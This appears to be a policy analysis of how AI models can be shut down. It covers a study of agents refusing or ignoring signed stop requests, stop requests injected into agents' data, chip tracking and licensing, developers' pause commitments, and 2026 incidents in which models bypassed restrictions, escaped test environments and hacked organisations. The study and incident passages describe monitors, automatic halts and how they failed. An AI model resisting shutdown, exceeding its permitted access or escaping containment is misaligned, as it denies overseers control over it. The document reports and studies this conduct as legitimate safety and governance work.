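The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message, but that works only if the agent complies. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents comply. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask to have the request's digital signature checked, which would show whether the request came from the trusted operator.

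The recordings came from 50 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified; 50 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work by typing commands; and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, in which real developers had worked with coding agents. The researchers tried six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording with seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. Agents failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

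The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without any signature check. In a further experiment, they hid false stop requests in files and data that the agents read while working. There, the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench tasks were as follows:

| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, with signature check | The same, without signature check | Stopped for a false request, out of 32 |
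|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Small percentages matter when there are many agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the July incident. If that many ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and behaved as they did in these tests, about four would carry on after a signed request and about 44 after an unsigned one.

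The last column shows that, without authentication, false requests can easily stop some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom failed to stop for a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the false ones, so anyone who could insert a sentence into its data could have halted it. Fable 5 rarely stopped for false requests, but without a way to check the sender, it also failed to stop for nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the signature check, it stopped for every genuine request on these tasks.

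A valid signature doesn't guarantee that an agent will comply. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. Some agents wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. When told to stop because its budget was running out, Kimi K3 treated the instruction as a reason to work faster. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents issued the next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. Another AI model classified the agents' stated reasons, which Biyani and colleagues acknowledge may not be the real ones.

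The tests are also limited evidence about a real shutdown. The researchers blocked the agents' commands, and an agent's reply that it is stopping doesn't prove that its program has ended for good. All the tasks were in software. The tests didn't cover whether an agent would try to prevent anyone from sending the request, which is arguably the more worrying behaviour.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two AI judges rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average scores were 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for SWE-chat, which was close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. A regulator that wanted realistic results would therefore do well to build its tests from recent recordings of real work.

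A developer carrying out a full shutdown shouldn't depend on any of this, because it can cut off the model's output at the servers whatever the agent replies. The results matter more to the wholesaler, which can't reach those servers and may only be able to stop an agent with a message or its own program.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

The checks described so far depend on the inspector knowing roughly where to look, but no register lists copies that have been stolen, hidden or downloaded by strangers. Al Bayan reports that California's experts acknowledge that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers.

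Deleting the weights wouldn't help the developer prove that no other copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector can't tell from the original how many copies people have made. An inspector who watches an engineer erase a disk learns only that this disk is empty. Developers face a related problem when they try to remove particular training data from a model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a deletion procedure that others can audit in detail, but notes that the procedure does not show that the data has been erased from backups, caches, saved intermediate versions or other copies.

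The developer can show an inspector a record of everywhere the weights have been since it created them. The record is most useful if the weights were hard to move. If they fill one terabyte and the data centre's outgoing connection is limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending out a complete copy would take about 28 hours of continuous transfer, which gives the people monitoring the connection a fair chance to notice. With a complete record, an inspector could reasonably conclude that a copy probably hadn't left. The record has to begin before the first suspicious event, so a regulator that first asked for it after ordering a shutdown would be too late.

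No record of a shutdown can account for copies that thieves or downloaders already hold. An accurate certificate would state this limit, confirm that the developer had stopped every copy it controlled, and describe any copies known or suspected to exist elsewhere. The word "shutdown" alone could easily lead the public to believe that the model no longer runs anywhere.

### What counting chips can show

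A hidden copy of a model still needs processors, which a government can count. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden data centre may be difficult to detect. Developers can also increasingly spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. They could start at once if they had permission to enter.

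Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are doing. To check their use, Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the verifier reruns a sample of them in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If the declared jobs used as much computing as the operator reported, the verifier can work out how much is left over. Rival states would find it hard to set up such a data centre. A regulator and a company under its jurisdiction should find it easier, although the company would still worry about exposing its secrets.

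The accounts of a developer's chips would have to be very accurate. For example, if a developer declared 100,000 chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, 1,000 would still be unaccounted for.

A thousand chips are too few for a large training run. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, they would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply. Chips three times as fast would still need about a year. An inspector worried only about a new frontier model could therefore accept the missing 1 percent.

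Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. If one copy needs 16 chips, the 1,000 chips could run 62 copies. If each copy served 20 agents at a time, the 62 copies could serve 1,240 agents, slightly more than the number that exchanged messages in July. To rule out even one copy, the inspectors could leave no more than 15 chips unexplained, or 0.015 percent of the total.

Spot checks run into the same difficulty. Suppose all 100,000 chips are in the building, and an inspector can pick any chip and find out which model it is running. If 1,000 are secretly running the forbidden model, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 16 are, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the inspector would have to check about 17,000 chips to raise it back to 95 percent.

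Most research on verification is of limited help with a shutdown. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller users can be left alone. Scher and Thiergart recommend limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would prevent the groups from training a large model together while still letting each group run one efficiently. These limits would suit a ban on training but would be nearly useless for confirming that a particular model is off. Scher and Thiergart regard monitoring every running copy as a difficult task in its own right.

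*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours building the means to halt frontier AI worldwide. It lists several open questions, including which computing power would need monitoring after a halt and how governments could make sure that known computing power isn't being used to violate the halt.

### Processors that need a renewed licence

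A regulator could stop a hidden copy of a model without finding it if the chips running it needed their authorisation renewed to keep working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing, in which each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. A chip that has used up its allowance shuts down or slows down until its owner obtains another key, so the regulator could refuse to renew the licences of chips that nobody could account for.

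Nobody has yet put such a scheme into general use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that manufacturers could deliver as an update to the chips' built-in software. It estimates that existing chips could support the scheme within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. Determined owners might still defeat it, but this could require expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The scheme would therefore offer some protection against a secret training run on that many chips, but less against a single copy of a model running on 16.

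*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" that would work even on hardware already in use, but expects that manufacturers would not build it in without laws or treaties. Chips sold before they did would mostly stay outside the scheme, unless their owners accepted the update.

The button's speed would depend on how much computation each licence covered. If a licence covered a week's computation at full speed, a chip running at full speed would stop within a week of being refused a new one, but a chip running at a quarter of its capacity could go on for four weeks. Smaller licences would shorten the delay but require more frequent renewals, and any failure at the licensing office would shut down more customers sooner. Licences with an expiry date would be simpler, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

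A plain licence also doesn't distinguish between models. A regulator that refused to renew it would stop everything on the chip, including a hospital's software unrelated to the emergency. A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, might avoid this. A separate processor would sit beside each AI chip in a protective enclosure and enforce agreed rules. According to Scher and Thiergart, the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the job the owner had declared, and the enclosure could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

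In principle, such a processor could refuse to run one particular model while still running others. It would also have to recognise fine-tuned versions of that model, which a simple hash of the weights couldn't do. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in July 2025, writing that many of the technologies in their report had yet to be built or stress-tested. They added that people could probably get around the ones that rely on chips or attached devices until research made substantial progress.

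Officials could abuse remote control over chips as they could any other shutdown power, and anyone who stole the licensing keys could grant or refuse licences. Baker and colleagues advise particular caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow down an emergency stop unless the approving parties had also rehearsed it.

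## What developers have promised, and what happened when models were stopped

No law in force requires developers to state when they would shut a model down. The closest equivalents are the safety policies that developers publish voluntarily. Their promises are mostly about whether to build or release a model, and much less about when to stop one that people already use. These policies played little part in decisions to stop models in 2026.

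### Promises to pause

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide from autumn 2023, advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards weren't in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made similar promises, including that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. In a February 2025 update on its progress, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it had first published five months before the summit.

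Anthropic had made a firm promise of its own by then. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

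The precise requirements in this policy caused problems almost immediately. The first version required tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. In October 2024 the company reported the delay, clarified how it measured the interval, and extended it to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often, and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. The delay did no harm and the reasons for the changes are respectable, but an outsider would find it harder to show that an argument was inadequate than that a deadline was missed.

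### Anthropic's present policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying that more than two years of experience had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

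The company therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Its remaining promises to delay stand in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
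| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument for its own | Delay until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Any other situation | None, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

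If Anthropic and a careless rival were each a month away from finishing a model of this kind, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards. This is probably when the public would most want a developer to have bound itself. Anthropic would reply that pausing would only put the rival ahead. That may be true, but without a binding promise, the company would make the decision when commercial pressure is greatest.

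The phrase "highly capable" narrows the promises further because it refers only to the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress roughly doubled its pace for reasons probably connected with automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain, equal to two normal years of progress. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pandemic pathogen, but could not automate research, would require stronger safeguards under the policy without triggering either promise to delay.

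Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count a model as crossing the threshold if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed because something else was holding research back. Its reason is that the trend might simply continue. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A legislature would face the same difficulty, but here the same company writes the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and bears the consequences if one has.

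Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. An outside review is required only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request an outside review.

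### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each dangerous capability. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its policy took competitors' actions into account almost a year before Anthropic's rewrite.

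Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready.

In all these texts, the developer measures what a model can do, compares the result with a threshold, and holds the model back if its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. A capability threshold works well for deciding whether to delay a release, because nobody yet depends on an unreleased model. Other events that could justify a shutdown, such as theft of the weights or an agent's escape, play little part in these promises to delay.

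### A model already in service

Perez found that the developers' frameworks make no provision for a model that is already running. That is nearly right, though a few passages come closer to making one than the finding suggests.

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models and must explain whether their benefits justify their risks. The company therefore has to reconsider its running models at least twice a year. The policy doesn't specify what would happen if Anthropic concluded that a model's benefits didn't justify its risks. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, and described this as a freedom it had always had. A developer can already stop its own model without a policy, and a shutdown condition is meant to limit its freedom to decide whether to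 do so.

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a "High" model without safeguards is harder to apply after the model is released. Suppose a model tests below the threshold at release, but six months later outsiders find a way of prompting it that raises its measured capability well above the threshold. On a narrow reading, the promise applied only on the day of release, so OpenAI kept it and has nothing more to do. On a broader reading, the promise applies every day that OpenAI offers the model to customers, so the company must withdraw it until the safeguards are ready. The broader reading better serves the rule's purpose, but a company under pressure could defend the narrow one.

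OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, responds to California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has already deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight. It therefore covers models to which a shutdown condition would apply, but a commitment to assess a running model is separate from a commitment to state when it must be shut down.

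The best counterexample to Perez's finding appeared six weeks after his paper. Under OpenAI's November rules for research, a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese-language 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The event is observable, one contact is enough, and nobody has to be persuaded to stop the job. However, the rule ends only that job and does not shut down the model.

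This condition is simple because OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so any contact with the internet is a breach. Once employees start using a model, OpenAI gives it wider internet access, along with access to the staff's messaging system and code repositories, so the same rule would quickly stop every job. At that stage, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitors for particular acts, such as sending out confidential data. Both are much harder to turn into a clear condition.

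### Whether the developers weakened their promises

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the policy group whose blueprint for federal law was discussed earlier, thinks voluntary promises have failed. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball claim that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments, with no outside standard to prevent it. They give no examples in that passage, and they describe some of the reinterpretation of commitments as alleged. They also argue for government standards, so a bad record for company standards helps their case.

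The charge against Anthropic is easy to support from the company's own texts. In 2025 it promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and in 2026 it wrote that it could not commit to its recommended safeguards unilaterally. Anthropic would answer, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, that its commitment to scaling safely hasn't changed. Its argument about careless rivals also deserves an answer. If Anthropic would have abandoned its old promise in a close race, it is at least being more honest about that in the new text.

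OpenAI's record is more mixed. It told Axios in August that it was rewriting its framework because most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Since July it has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release, neither of which was in its 2025 framework. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

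Anthropic, too, took on new duties when it rewrote its policy. It must produce the regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress against the roadmap. The new policy is stronger on reporting but has a weaker promise to stop. That is a loss for people who want shutdown conditions, because a developer can report candidly that a model is dangerous and still keep it running.

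These policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It logs the changes publicly and its board must approve them, which is better than editing the policy quietly, but a customer or a rival could hardly have relied on any one version for long.

### The stops of 2026

Three of the year's stops are well enough documented to compare:

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September |
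|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A government directive | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | A model in training reached an outside chatbot |
| Published condition | None | A threshold for halting development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | A 30-minute rule that probably applied |
| What stopped | Customers' access to two models | Some training, and research jobs with risky tools | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
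| Length | 19 days | Two weeks for the main pause, longer for some jobs | 11 days |
| Terms for restarting | A filter against the known bypass | New security standards, applied job by job | Tested repairs, and a fresh start for the model involved |

None of them was a full shutdown. The only action in 2026 that came close was when OpenAI ended the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

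### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. In Fable 5, filters called classifiers diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all of them. Perez cites an Axios report that the government had given the company 90 minutes.

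The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials described, only verbally, a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with this sort of weakness, no developer could release anything new.

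If Anthropic's description is accurate, its objection is strong. It had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect and that it expected people to find narrow bypasses. Testers, including the U.S. government, had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities. However, the directive remains unpublished, and almost everything known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which disputed it.

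The version of Anthropic's policy in force in June, like the current one, had four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It had none for hacking, which Anthropic handled through other safeguards, so even a serious bypass would not have met any published condition for withdrawing the model. Anthropic accepts in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, if a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

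The withdrawal affected only access to the two models. Anthropic kept its other models in service and did not mention ending any training or research in its statement. To restore access, the company trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

In the same month OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and under protest. The delay was based on voluntary agreements for early testing rather than a statute, and the model came out on 9 July. Delaying a model's release disappoints customers, but it doesn't break anything they have already built.

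### OpenAI's pauses

In July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its employees' use of an experimental model designed to work by itself for long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, the model had posted to public repositories on the software site GitHub after staff told it to communicate only through Slack, a messaging service. OpenAI attributed the pause to "incidents like these", an explanation that doesn't specify a threshold for pausing a model. It then closed the gaps the model had used and restored limited access.

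The August pause went much further. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without giving an end date. After the break-in, it had already halted research jobs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access.

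Part of the reason was Astra, a stronger model OpenAI was preparing. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Of the year's stops, this one is the most clearly tied to a published threshold. But OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, and it chose the extent and length of the pause itself.

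OpenAI restarted the suspended Astra jobs job by job. According to the technology site TechSpot, they first needed better isolation from other systems and from the network, fewer privileges, security logs, and simulated attacks to test the whole arrangement. OpenAI moved its safety research to the new environments first. When it announced these measures on 18 August, a significant number of jobs had not yet restarted. The requirements are detailed and sensible, but OpenAI wrote them after the stop and judged for itself whether each job met them.

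OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Software inspects signals inside the model as it produces each fragment of text and passes anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. This adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

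Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. By late September, it had admitted that its agents had also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### The September escape

OpenAI's 30-minute rule was soon tested. It requires staff to pause a flagged activity unless they can show that the alarm is false, and it covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

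The research model that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September was trying to answer a research question. It got out through a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff didn't pause the run until about two hours and 45 minutes after the escape. The rule probably applied to a model of this kind, and if so, they should have paused the run within 45 minutes.

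There was a published condition, the event was fairly clear, and the monitor noticed it promptly. The staff still missed the deadline by two hours because they had expected a machine to act and weren't sure what to do when it didn't. This failure is easier to correct than the one in June, when nobody had a rule to apply to the first alarm before the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It would resume after checking that its repairs worked and completing further simulated attacks. It would not continue training the model that had escaped, but would start a new run with changes meant to improve the model's behaviour. Closing the hole blocks only the route this model found, while a new run might also correct whatever made it look for one, though OpenAI can't be certain of that in advance. Work resumed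 on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

### A halt in 35 seconds

OpenAI built Control Room, the halt system described earlier, in direct response to the events of September. It put the system in the software that runs the models because that software is more uniform than the research programs, which are numerous and change constantly. A halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores recent permissions instead of checking them each time. The company is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

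The 35 seconds count only from when Control Room receives the order to stop, and in September that order was missing. A second AI model watches each frontier model in training and can now send the order itself, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider. If the same alert had triggered an automatic order in September, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes of the escape, and detection would have taken almost all of that time. If people have to assess the alert first, the halt could still come an hour after the event, because the August targets allow 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to assess it.

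A model that can order a shutdown may stop harmless work or miss what a cleverer model is doing. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, how often it has ended a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor is too cautious or not cautious enough.

Two other features of Control Room are relevant to earlier failures. Raj reports that every research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the job is acceptably safe. Together with the jobs' identity numbers, the safety cases give OpenAI a record of what is running and why. The Insider reports that OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. Such a check might have found the version of the research model that staff overlooked in July. Neither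 feature applies to copies held by cloud companies or customers, because Control Room covers only OpenAI's research.

### What recorded incidents show

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in having the staff, monitors and servers to stop their own models. Perez's study of recorded incidents covers a much wider range of AI systems. Two language models from different companies independently classified each of some 1,400 incidents of harm, following instructions Perez had fixed beforehand. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained for analysis. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was usually legal authority.

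The pattern reverses for autonomous systems, where authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Authority was missing in 501 of the other 597 cases, or 84 percent, compared with 14 percent for autonomous systems. A plausible explanation is that a website can easily take down a fake video but may have no duty to do so, whereas the owner of a runaway robot has the right to stop it but may have no way to do so in time. The September escape resembles the robot example, because OpenAI needed nobody's permission to end its own run but the mechanism for doing so failed. Anthropic's case in June was different, since the government found a legal route and the company could switch the models off, but only for everybody at once.

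Fixing the instructions in advance kept Perez from adjusting the categories to suit the results. Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, though both may make the same mistakes because they learned from much the same text. The instruction to count deepfakes spread on platforms as a legal gap also raised the figure for missing authority. The size of that increase matters to anyone who wants to use the figure to argue for new powers.

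There are only 35 autonomous cases, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. Technology was lacking in 30 of them, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent. The more serious problem is that most of these cases involved vehicles and robots. The difficulty of stopping a car safely in traffic is weak evidence of whether a developer can find and halt every copy of a language model.

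Because the records cover only harmful incidents, they also leave out AI systems that somebody stopped before any harm occurred. OpenAI's two-week pause in August may or may not have prevented another break-in, but it would not appear in Perez's data either way. The 80 percent figure therefore measures how often people stop an AI system after it has done harm, and probably understates how often they stop one at all.

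## Whether to fix the conditions in advance or leave them to judgment

In most of the stops of 2026, officials or staff decided what to do during the incident. Someone deciding at that point knows what the model has done, which nobody could have known when writing a plan before training. But that person is also under much more pressure, and the argument for fixing conditions early is that the pressure may harm the decision more than the extra knowledge helps it.

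### Pressure at the moment of decision

A developer that shuts down a successful model loses revenue at once, while the harm it prevents is uncertain, may be far off, and would mostly affect other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Investors and long-term contracts add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed for years ahead. A company with commitments that large would struggle without the income from its main model.

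Economists have studied a similar problem in people who mean to save and then don't. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) models a person who plans how to divide money between spending, c, and saving, k. Beforehand, the person values the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where θ is how urgent the need to spend turns out to be. When the time comes, the person values it at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1, so the future counts for less than it did in the plan.

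Suppose a shutdown costs $200 million and would avert an expected $300 million of harm. A developer deciding in advance would plan to shut the model down. But if it gives the later harm half its weight when it has to act (β = 0.5), it counts the harm as $150 million and keeps the model running, although it has learned nothing that would justify changing its mind.

Removing all later choice would be best if temptation were the only problem, but the person also learns θ only when the time comes, and a rigid plan could not use that knowledge. Under certain assumptions about how θ varies, the best rule in the model is a minimum amount of saving, with freedom to save more. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can also include "money burning", deliberately wasting resources to make the tempting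 choice less attractive.

The equivalent rule for a developer would list events after which it must shut its AI model down, and leave it free to do so on other occasions. A developer that kept the model running after a listed event might face a penalty, such as having to pay for an outside review. The rule is adapted from an economic model of household saving, which is too different from AI to show that the rule would work.

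The trade-off exists only because nobody else can observe how urgent the person's need is. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify it, a contract could specify the right choice for every case and temptation would no longer matter. This point applies more directly to shutting down a model, where the conditions most worth fixing in advance are those an outsider can check, such as an agent signing in with credentials that nobody gave it. The case for judgment is stronger where only the developer's staff can assess the important facts.

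### Why a level-headed developer might still want a rule

The classic argument for rules, which doesn't depend on temptation, comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). The paper showed that a government with good aims and good information can still get a worse result by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never protect houses there, they wouldn't build any. But they know that once enough houses are standing, it will be sensible for the government to build dams and levees. So they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. Each of the government's decisions is the best one available at the time, but the outcome is still bad. The problem arises whenever people's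 early choices depend on what they expect the decision-maker to do later.

Customers who build on an AI model are in much the same position as the people on the flood plain. A hospital that expects the developer never to shut the model down has little reason to pay for a backup. Once thousands of customers have reasoned this way, a shutdown would do so much damage that the developer can honestly conclude it should keep running a model it has doubts about. If customers had believed from the start that the developer would act on its shutdown condition, more of them would have bought backups, and the damage from a shutdown would have been tolerable.

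This makes the timing of the promise important. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early chatbots: Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. Once a model is in hospitals and power stations, it is too late for its developer to start considering when it would shut the model down.

### If-then commitments

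Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets out the version of this idea that has most influenced AI companies, the if-then commitment. In such a commitment, like those in Anthropic's first policy, a developer promises to hold back a model that has a certain dangerous capability until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea in 2023 and had urged companies to adopt it, so the primer is an advocate's account, though it discusses the drawbacks at length.

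Its main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model able to give a malicious person without relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. The developer of such a model would have to ensure that determined users couldn't get this help from it and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that couldn't ensure both should not deploy or even store the model. Ruling out storage goes further than a full shutdown under SB 1047, which would have left the weights on a disk.

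People who disagree about when such a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what should happen if it does, which is an advantage because forecasts differ so widely. Someone who expects no such capability for decades should expect the commitment to require little beyond the testing.

Because tests can't show exactly when a model reaches the tripwire, Karnofsky suggests that the developer leave a buffer by acting when tests indicate that the capability is near. The commitment also gives the developer something to plan for. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards.

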